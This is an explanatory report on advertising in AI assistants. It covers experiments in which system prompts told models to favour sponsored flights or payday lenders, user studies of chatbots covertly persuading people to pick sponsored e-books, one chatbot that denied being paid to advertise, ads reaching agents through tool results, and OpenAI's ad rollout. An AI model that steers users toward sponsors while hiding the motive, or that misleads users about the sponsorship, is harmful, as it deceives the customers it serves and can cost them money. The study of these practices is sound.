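P is the probability that the model suggests the sponsored flight. The sponsored fare is cₛ, the other fare is cₙ, the customer's wealth is w and the commission rate is r. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A large β means the model's suggestion depends heavily on how much the extra cost hurts the customer, and a large γ means it depends heavily on what the company earns.

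If the fares are $1,350 and $600, the extra $750 is 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000 and 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000. On the $1,350 fare, the site earns $13.50 at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded to the commission. They seem to have treated the request to favour sponsors as a standing preference, given it less weight when the customer was poor, and mostly ignored how much the business stood to earn.

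When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still suggested the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

### Study help and payday loans

In the last set of tests, a general assistant had instructions to promote certain sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Some users asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Every model tried to solve the problem itself. Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

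Other users were short of money. One couldn't pay the rent, one needed insulin for a younger brother, and one had gambled away their savings. The sponsors were the payday lenders Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer small short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of replies, while every other model did so in at least 60%.

GPT-5.1 left out the harmless study services in one test but often recommended the lenders in the other, and Claude did the reverse. So a business can't assume that a model that rarely promotes one kind of sponsor will rarely promote another.

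### The reproduction, and three errors it caught

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models suggested the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models did so in 53%. All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer was richer.

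Both teams used a language model as a judge to read the flight replies and classify them. Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the experiment from the paper's written description, and got badly wrong results for three reasons:

- **The judge ran out of room.** They had limited its output to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One judge used all 64 on its private reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every trial as unclear. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%. They raised the limit to 1,024.
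- **Some answers went missing.** Several models put their reply in the data field meant for reasoning and left the normal field empty. The software stored a blank, so the judge never saw the reply. This made those models look less inclined to bring up a sponsor than they were.
- **The judge read the wrong text.** It saw the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and concluded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, against roughly 96% in the original paper. Removing the reasoning before judging fixed this.

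A paper published after the third error would have reported that AI models readily disclose sponsorship. None of the three errors would have caused a crash or an error message.

The choice of judge still matters after these fixes. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, which put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. The 46.9% average comes from GPT-4o, which gave the lowest rate and was the judge Wu and colleagues had used. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini put the rate of hidden sponsorship at 33% and 34%, while the third judge, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, put it at 5%. The finding that many models favour sponsors holds with all three judges, but the hiding rates in the first table depend heavily on what one judge counts as clear disclosure.

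Maier and colleagues report an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5, close to the original paper's 0.86, but the two figures appear to be on different scales. Their 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while the original figures appear to be probabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 has an α of 0.00 in the original table and never suggested the sponsor in that test, whereas a log-odds of zero would mean a probability of 50%. The fair comparison is therefore probably 69% with 86%, so the match looks weaker than Maier and colleagues suggest.

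The check on wealth and commission is more convincing. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate at which GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored option by only a few percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points.

### What a customer can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the customer's message. The most effective was a request for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the average sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

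The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the sentence also included an instruction to choose by price. Another version, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, cut the rate for open-weight models to 2.4%. Most of the effect probably comes from the customer stating a criterion that leaves the model little room to favour anyone, though nobody tested a request for a table alone.

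The two flights were also designed to be much alike except in price, so the cheaper one was the right answer. Someone choosing a vacuum cleaner may care about noise, and "pick the cheapest" would rule out the £300 model even if it suited them. Asking the assistant to compare weight, noise and price side by side is more useful there, though a biased assistant could still choose which features to include.

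Telling the assistant to drop its role and act as an independent adviser worked much less well, and open-weight models still suggested the sponsor 20% of the time. One model, Gemma 4 E4B, suggested it as often as before. A shop's assistant may therefore promise a customer that it will be impartial and still favour the sponsor.

A business can also reduce the bias, but in this test its instructions did less than the customer's request. When Maier and colleagues added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt telling it to act only in the customer's interest, its sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26%. The rate fell to zero when the customer asked for a table and the cheapest flight.

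### Counting by keyword

In the reproduction, the ten open-weight models were counted as promoting a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues used a text search instead of a judge, and counted any reply containing a lender's name, "payday loan", "payday lender" or "title loan" as promotion.

Keyword counting avoids disagreements between judges, but it counts "Whatever you do, avoid payday loans" as a promotion. It also counts a reply that suggests a payment plan, a charity and a credit union before mentioning payday loans with a warning about the interest. A model that never names either sponsor can still score 100%.

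Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that fewer than 2% of matches were negative mentions. That sample is too small to support the figure, because even if it contained no negative mentions, the usual rule of thumb gives a 95% upper limit of about 10%. At that limit, more than 850 of the 958 matches would still not be negative mentions, so the result remains bad.

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. An assistant with no sponsor might also mention payday loans to people who say they can't pay the rent. Qiu and Mei's comparison, with and without the sponsor's line, would show how much the sponsorship adds, but neither team reports running it for the loans or the flights. This matters less for the flights, because a model with no sponsor is unlikely to suggest a ticket at twice the price.

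### Whom the agent works for

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the assistant always worked for the booking site. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) instead had AI agents shop for buyers in a mock online marketplace. A "Sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to choose a product, so agents that shop for a buyer seem to treat paid placement as a reason for caution.

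In September 2026, Wadi and Ma varied the party for whom a shopping agent acts, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the agent penalises sponsored items less when the system prompt says it works for a booking platform. A single line about whom the agent works for can therefore change how it treats the same label on the same product.

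A much smaller test points the same way. For *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, a paper from the company AISO Boost, Tannenbaum (2026) gave GPT-5-nano five invented product descriptions, instructing it first to act as a general assistant and then as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant in two, but each clearly chose the right product in only three. Some replies also made offers the model couldn't carry out. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and the company has a commercial interest in specialised sales agents, but the result suggests that a sales role makes a model pushier more reliably than it improves its advice.

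### Ads that reach the agent through its tools

An agent can also encounter advertising that neither its developer nor its deployer added. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools such as a product search. The model reads the tool's reply before it answers, and the tool's operator can include a sponsored product in that reply.

Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 addresses that might host an MCP server, and 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. The researchers then sent harmless test queries to tools that only read information, and examined the code of 122,656 packages that people can install on their own machines. They found signs of advertising on 579 servers (0.57%) and in 52 packages (0.04%). In the tests, 226 servers returned ads.

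This market is still tiny, though 173 ad networks are already trying to sell to it. The true number of servers with ads is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't access anything behind a login and tried only a few queries on each tool.

The ads the researchers did find were poorly labelled, and only 9.3% of the 6,499 carried an explicit sponsored label. 42.2% had no label and also didn't name the advertiser, explain why the ad was shown, disclose the commercial relationship or separate the ad from ordinary results. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Commissions were behind most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify, and on about half of the 226 servers the operator had inserted the ads itself, so a rule that covered only ad networks would miss many of them.

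The ads also depended on what the user seemed to want. The team scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing its topic lowered the overlap by 0.42 on average, and changing only its purpose lowered it by 0.40. An agent could therefore get quite different paid links for "vacuum cleaners" and "buy vacuum cleaners online". The labelling did not improve when the user was ready to buy.

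Whether the user learns about any of this depends on the model, which may ignore the ad, pass it on with the label or recommend the product without the label. The experiment didn't measure which of these happens, but Wu and colleagues' results on hidden sponsorship are not encouraging. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results mark each ad in a standard field, so that the app on the user's screen can show the label whatever the model writes.

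### What this means for live products

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. Wu and colleagues put the sponsor in the system prompt, which the answering model read, whereas OpenAI says a separate system places ads below the finished answer. Wu and colleagues' results support that separation, because they suggest that many models would otherwise favour sponsors in their answers.

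The set-up is much closer to a shop's own assistant, where the shop can add "try to guide customers towards the £300 model" to the system prompt in a few seconds. The experiments suggest that many models would then do so for a large share of customers, usually without lying and often without mentioning the shop's reason. The experiments don't show how many shops have written such an instruction. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents for commission steering, found no public measurement of it in any live service. Travel companies compare versions of their assistants by counting bookings, which doesn't show whether customers got the best flight or the one with the highest commission.

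If a shop reveals which model it uses, an outsider could partly check for steering by giving that model the same question and product list without the shop's instructions. A large difference between the two sets of answers would suggest steering, although the shop may have good reasons for some of its instructions.

The tests were also simpler than most shopping. The model saw two flights and one message from the customer, and had to choose a flight. In some trials it was told to add nothing to its suggestion, which left no room for a disclosure. Real assistants can ask about budgets, search a catalogue and remember past visits. Wu and colleagues note that the results could change if a model had tools and memory, or if it were trained to prefer a sponsor instead of being asked to.

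No one has run these flight and loan experiments on the newest public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7. The newest commercial models Wu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some model families improved over time and others got worse, so these results don't show whether the newer models still favour sponsors.

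### Is the model just doing its job?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the models did what a safe AI should do by following the researchers' instructions to favour sponsors. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, that a wealthy traveller might happily pay more for Emirates, and that none of the customers asked about sponsorship.

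Much of this is right. Shops have long asked their staff to recommend certain products, and the developers' rules let a deployer promote its products. A model that refused to mention a partner airline would be useless to a travel site. The point about preferred airlines is weaker, because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsored flight was as likely to be on a worse airline as a better one.

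The defence fails where the model did not follow its instructions. When Wu and colleagues added a line telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both generally suggested the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time. The system prompt still asked them to favour sponsors, which conflicted with the new line, but the word "only" should have given the customer's interest priority.

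It also fails for the payday loans. The instruction was to promote the lenders only when that was necessary for the user's benefit, so an obedient model could leave them out. A high-cost loan seems unlikely to be necessary for someone who has just gambled away their savings. Claude almost never suggested one, and it followed the instruction no less than the other models did.

The difficult cases are those where the model follows a lawful instruction that the customer doesn't know about. Customers may suspect such an instruction on a shop's own website, but they have no such warning when they send an agent to buy something. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, proposes that agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* says that either agents work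 for their users or users must understand when an agent is working for a company.

The institute's second option would permit Reply C from an assistant that clearly belongs to the shop. But it relies on customers knowing whom they are talking to, and on that knowledge affecting what they buy. That is far from guaranteed, since *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that people chose sponsored books much more often when an AI promoted them in conversation than when a search engine listed them.

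## Do people notice when an AI is selling, and do labels help?

The flight and loan experiments had no human customers, so they measured only what a model writes. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 2,012 people chose an e-book, some with an assistant that was secretly trying to sell them a particular one. The researchers published their predictions in advance, and several turned out to be wrong.

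### Five ways to sell an e-book

The participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. Each one searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked a book to receive after the study. Of the books each person saw, software randomly designated a fifth as sponsored. No publisher had paid for this, and because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

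Random marking also provides the baseline. The chatbot fetched five books at a time to match a request, and one of the five was sponsored. A person who took no notice of the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- a search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, without a label;
- a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but used the ordinary catalogue descriptions;
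- a chatbot with instructions to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship;
- a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them;
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly, so that nobody would notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning the truth |
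|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chat persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat persuasion, aim concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Chatting alone made little difference. The search page did not sell significantly more sponsored books than chance, and the chatbot that merely listed the sponsored book first did only slightly better. Sales rose sharply when the chatbot argued for the book. When it concealed its aim, the gain over chance fell by about half, but it still sold twice as many sponsored books as expected by chance.

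The ratio of 61.2% to 22.4%, which Salvi and colleagues describe as nearly a tripling, may overstate the chatbot's advantage. Advertisers pay well for top positions in real search results, which suggests those positions usually have an effect of more than two percentage points.

The five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B) were about equally persuasive. That is surprising given the flight experiments, where Claude favoured the sponsor far less than Grok did, but the book prompt was much blunter and also told the models that participants had consented to being deceived. A real shop could not truthfully say this about its customers, so a model that follows its developer's honesty rules might push less hard there.

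### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants were asked "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw the books from their session and picked the ones they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

Under open persuasion, 22.3% of people said they had noticed bias, and on average about 80% of the books they thought the chatbot was pushing were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of about 18%. Most people suspected nothing, but those who noticed bias could usually tell which book the chatbot was pushing.

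Some of the suspicion was general wariness. On the search page, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24% of their picks were sponsored, which is about what guessing would produce.

The score is least informative for the version with labels. Everyone who used that version had received a warning, yet 60% said they noticed no bias. Some of them may have missed the labels or forgotten the warning. Others may have seen both and decided that openly promoting books isn't bias. The questionnaire didn't include a question about whether people had seen the labels, so the 35.1% score can't separate these groups.

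### What keeping the book proves

Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people valued what they had chosen. Each participant could keep the book or swap it for $1. Depending on the version, 30% to 39% kept it, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

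The researchers then told participants about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Under open persuasion, about 152 people had first kept their book. Of these, 26 switched to the dollar, while five other people switched from the dollar to the book.

So most people did not regret their choice when they found out. This is good evidence that the chatbots didn't talk them into books they thought worthless, but it doesn't show that the persuasion was harmless.

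The main reason is that the alternative to keeping the sponsored book was a dollar, not another book. Someone who would have enjoyed one of the other four books more could still reasonably keep the sponsored one. A better test would have let people choose again from the same five books with neutral descriptions.

Participants also judged the book after hearing the sales pitch but before reading it. Successful exaggeration makes people want to keep a product, so a high rate of keeping could result from either good advice or effective overselling. A customer who wrongly believes that the £300 vacuum cleaner is the quietest on sale would also refuse a small sum to give it up.

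The experiment also limited the possible harm, because all five books matched the request and every book in the catalogue cost between $2.99 and $10. In the flight experiments, the sponsored ticket cost about twice as much as the other one.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people in the test who chatted did not keep their books more often than people who searched. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them much keener to own one. That would help a publisher competing for readers more than a shop that earns the same on every title.

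### Ads inside a cover letter

People choosing an e-book at least know that they are shopping. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, studied ads in a chatbot that people were using for other things.

The 179 participants thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They asked it to write stories, plan meals and draft cover letters. One group got ordinary answers, a second got answers with products worked into the text, and a third got the same kind of ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, so each combination of group and model had only about 30 people.

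Most people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the links were references. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

People who used GPT-4o rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. The ads don't seem to have improved the answers. In a separate test on a smaller model, an AI judge scored the version with ads lower in every category. Participants may have liked the specific names and links.

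About half of those who got the "Sponsored" link said they didn't notice it, and only four people clicked it. Roughly 18 instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise. That person had looked for a disclosure in the chat itself and got a misleading answer.

Participants rated GPT-4o lower when the link was present, but still found the labelled answers more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones. Opinions became much harsher once participants understood what the study was about, and many called the ads manipulative or intrusive. Part of this reaction may come from the questionnaire, which asked whether the chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

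*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) presents the research to general readers. Most participants did see the brands, so the headline is fair if it means that people don't recognise the ads as ads. The study doesn't show that the ads sold anything, because only seven people clicked any link. The chatbot put an ad in every reply where one was remotely relevant, nearly eight per conversation, so a company that advertised less often would be harder to catch.

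### Where people want the ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, looked at where an ad should go in an answer. They took 258 conversations, matched each with a short ad, and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice, and which they preferred overall. They did this once with unlabelled ads and once with ads marked "Sponsored", for a total of 18,576 judgements.

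The researchers turned the comparisons into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position that people neither favour nor avoid gets about 0.25. Leaving out ties, the rate at which one position beats another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores.

Without a label, people preferred the ad late in the answer (0.352) to the ad after it (0.281), choosing the late ad in about 56% of the comparisons that had a winner. With a label, they preferred the ad after the answer (0.364) to the late one (0.252), choosing the ad after the answer in about 59% of such comparisons. The ad before the answer was the least popular both times, scoring 0.132 without a label and 0.176 with one.

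These results support OpenAI's layout for ChatGPT, which puts a labelled ad below the answer. People also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad in that position, so it suits both users and advertisers. Without a label, their interests differ, because people prefer an ad inside the answer but say they would be more likely to click one at the end.

A company that used user ratings to decide where to place unlabelled ads would therefore put them inside the answer, where they are easiest to mistake for advice. High ratings don't show that users recognise the ads. The people in this study knew about the ad because the questions mentioned it, so the results can't show how many would otherwise have missed it.

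Companies can't easily replace these human raters with AI. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons, and even the most consistent one changed its answer about a quarter of the time when the two versions swapped places.

### Why a label can fail

A label helps a customer only if the customer sees it, understands that it signals a commercial motive, and gives the advice less weight.

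Many people miss small labels. Half of Tang and colleagues' participants overlooked the blue link. Better design can largely solve that problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) put a label on a card before the chat and kept a banner on the screen throughout, and 97.8% of people remembered it.

The label still didn't protect people from being persuaded. In that experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue and was instructed to hide its aim. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and people who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points. The label gave them no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

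A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its goal. Their views moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The subject was politics, not shopping, and the researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure made the difference. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal probably alarms people more than learning that it is trying to sell them something.

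Salvi and colleagues' label did much less. It cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, about a seventh of the 41-point effect above chance, and the difference was not statistically significant. The label may still have had an effect, because the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, and their margin of error allows for a fall of up to 15. Even a 15-point fall would be only about 37% of the 41-point effect. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

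Missing the label is unlikely to explain that result, since participants also got a warning. They seem not to have grasped what the label meant for the advice until the debriefing. After that full explanation, people who had seen labels throughout gave up their books at almost the same rate as people who had seen none. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the word "Sponsored" without applying it to the chatbot's arguments.

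A participant could also have understood the label and still wanted the book. But sponsorship was random and the chatbot praised the sponsored book whatever its merits, so the praise was worthless as advice. Someone who ignored it would have picked the sponsored book about one time in five. More than half of the labelled group picked it, so most people can't have discounted the praise nearly enough.

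The chatbots' tactics help explain this. They described the sponsored book at greater length and matched it to the person's tastes, while adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot criticized or neglected the others, although this is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used. A "Sponsored" label marks the book the chatbot praises but not its lukewarm descriptions of the other four.

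In the labelled version, the chatbots kept using the same tactics and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A shop's AI assistant could do the same by calling the £300 vacuum cleaner "our featured partner model".

A label on the recommendation would also miss any steering that happens earlier. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes how a platform could choose its questions to suit a sponsor. If the shop's assistant asks, "How much does noise matter to you?" and never asks about the budget, the customer will probably say that noise matters. The assistant can then honestly recommend the quieter £300 model based on that answer. The paper tests this with simulated shoppers, so it shows that the method could work but not how people would respond.

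### What labels on influencers' posts suggest

In 2017 Boerman, Willemsen and Van der Aa found that a sponsorship label on Facebook posts made people think more about the persuasive purpose when a celebrity had posted the message, but not when the brand had. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw the general lesson that a disclosure matters when it reveals a motive people hadn't already guessed.

If that holds for AI, a label should do more in a general-purpose assistant than on a shop's own website, where customers already expect a sales pitch. The label would also have to disclose the relevant motive. "You are chatting with an AI" discloses no motive, and "Sponsored" discloses only that money is involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a label has the best chance of working if it discloses the whole arrangement, as in "We have told this assistant to recommend the £300 model, which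 earns us £75 more."

Reply B, in which the shop's assistant admits the larger margin, comes close to this. The experiments suggest that the admission would weaken the sales pitch but not eliminate its effect. It might also hurt the shop, because people who read the political chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted tougher penalties for it. An honest shop would risk this while a competitor that stayed silent would not, which is a reason to make such disclosures compulsory.

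The wording of short labels may also matter, but none of these experiments compared wordings. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had switched from "Sponsored" to "Ad", the word that British research favours. However, lawyers describing the UK launch in August still gave the label as "Sponsored".

### From the laboratory to live products

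No one has published a direct repeat of the e-book experiment. The closest support is an earlier study, Werner et al. (2024), which also found that a chatbot could steer consumers without their noticing, though the choices they faced were much simpler.

E-books are cheap, and choosing one is a matter of taste. People buying a £300 vacuum cleaner might resist more, because they compare prices and read reviews, or they might rely on the assistant more, because they know less about motors. Each participant also shopped only once. Over several months, customers could come to trust an assistant that had served them well, or become suspicious after one bad purchase. Salvi and colleagues expect that real advertisers could do better than their experiment, because they would match products to people instead of picking sponsors at random.

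The persuasion came from the researchers' prompts, and no live product is known to use anything similar. ChatGPT's ads appear closer to the version with placement but no persuasion. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a count by a company that sells search-marketing tools, found that the advertiser was missing from the answer's sources in 96% of ad placements. About one ad in seven had nothing to do with the user's question, which should make those ads easy to recognise. The count has no ad-free comparison, so it can't show whether ads influence answers.

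Some field evidence suggests that what an assistant writes affects what people do next. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) links the AI conversations of people in a browsing panel to their later searches and website visits. It concludes that when an assistant names a brand, people who had shown no interest in it can move towards it. The study was observational, so some of those people may have been about to look for the brand anyway. It covers brand mentions in general, not paid ones.

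In an Ipsos poll from February 2026, 63% of US adults said that ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. A month later, OpenAI reported no fall in trust during its own ad pilot. Both can be true, since people can object to advertising in principle and still use a product whose ads sit in a separate box. Tang and colleagues' participants also objected strongly, but many had already rated the answers highly before they realised that the products in them were ads.

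## Do the lines hold when money is at stake?

ChatGPT's users seem willing to put up with ads in a separate box. But OpenAI has a financial incentive to enlarge the box, move it closer to the answer or fade its label. Web search engines have had the same incentive for more than 25 years, so their record is the closest guide to what AI companies may do.

### What happened to search

In their 1998 paper describing Google, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by ads to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Simon quotes this line in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* and notes that Google now earns most of its revenue from ads. Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone", where their prototype's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They doubted that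 a search engine paid by phone companies could defend that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page thought the market would punish obvious bias. Open Text, an early search engine, had caused an uproar by selling top places in its results. But they expected people to tolerate a small bonus added to the scores of friendly companies, because the bonus would be hard to detect. Google began selling ads two years later.

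In 2001 a consumer group, Commercial Alert, complained to the FTC that several search engines were mixing paid listings with ordinary ones. FTC staff took no action against the companies, but in June 2002 they wrote to search engines asking them to distinguish paid results clearly. In June 2013 they wrote to 24 search companies, saying that the industry had followed the earlier advice at first but that ad markings had since become less noticeable, especially for ads directly above the ordinary results. They asked for stronger shading or borders, easily readable labels, and a spoken disclosure when a voice service reads out paid results. The request for spoken disclosure would also apply to a talking chatbot.

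Over the years, Google made the ads in its search results look more like ordinary results. It once put a coloured background behind the ads above its results, which grew paler over time. In late 2013 it replaced the background with a small yellow "Ad" marker, and in 2016 it made the marker green, like the web address next to it. In January 2020 it gave ordinary results small icons in the spot where ads had their marker, then backed down within two weeks after people complained that they could hardly tell the two apart. In 2025 it made the labelling more prominent by grouping text ads under a larger "Sponsored results" heading, with a button to hide them.

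Clear labels on search ads cost money because fewer people click the ads. In an experiment published in 2012, Edelman and Gilchrist changed the label for a random set of users. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored link" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ad". In 2017 Lewandowski and colleagues asked 1,000 German internet users to mark the ads and the ordinary results on screenshots of Google pages. Only 1.3% marked everything correctly, and people who couldn't tell the two apart chose ads about twice as often as those who could.

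Google also changed its position on paid placement. Its founders told prospective shareholders in 2004 that the company did not accept payment for its search results or for inclusion in them. In 2012 Google turned its free product search into Google Shopping, where only shops that paid could appear, and it did not bring back free listings until 2020. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.4 billion for promoting its own shopping service above its rivals' in ordinary search results, a bias that involved no outside advertiser.

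Google's promise not to sell rankings in ordinary web results has held up better. Rivals, regulators and courts have examined the company for two decades, and nobody has shown that an advertiser can buy a higher ranking. But in 2019 Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained in an email that search was "getting too close to the money" while colleagues on the business side pressed for more searches. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case. Google maintains that its ad systems don't affect ordinary results.

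If AI assistants go the same way, the promise about answers will probably survive, and most of the change will happen around the answers.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he thought of ads as a "last resort" and found ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling". By March 2025 he was open to taking a fee of about 2% when people bought something they had found through ChatGPT, but not to selling better placement. In June 2025 he said he wasn't totally against ads, but that changing an answer for payment would destroy trust.

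Altman reversed his position on ads within two years but kept his position on paid answers. Netflix also reversed its position on ads. Simon recalls that Reed Hastings called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, and that the company's ad revenue passed $1.5 billion in 2025.

PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content. The following month, OpenAI published its five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, called answer independence the most important.

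The business then grew quickly. OpenAI began its test on 9 February and opened self-service buying in May. On 31 August it announced that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In September it opened ChatGPT ads to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

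The table compares the January plan with the position in the autumn. Most entries come from OpenAI's own posts, but the one on logged-out users comes from Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, and the $200,000 minimum comes from Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

| | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer independence** | Ads "do not influence the answers" | The same promise, repeated on 31 August |
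| **Labels** | Always labelled and separate | The same promise |
| **Where ads appear** | At the bottom of answers | Also while ChatGPT is working, and in separate chats with Sponsored Agents |
| **What OpenAI uses to choose them** | The current conversation | Also past chats and other ChatGPT activity, depending on country and settings |
| **Who sees them** | Logged-in US adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users in 89 countries; by May, logged-out users in the US too |
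| **How advertisers buy** | By invitation, committing at least $200,000 each | Self-service, mostly paying by click or bidding for outcomes such as sales |

The wording on answer independence has barely changed, and OpenAI has extended the separation between ads and answers to new formats. Conversations with a Sponsored Agent carry an ad label and are kept separate from both ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

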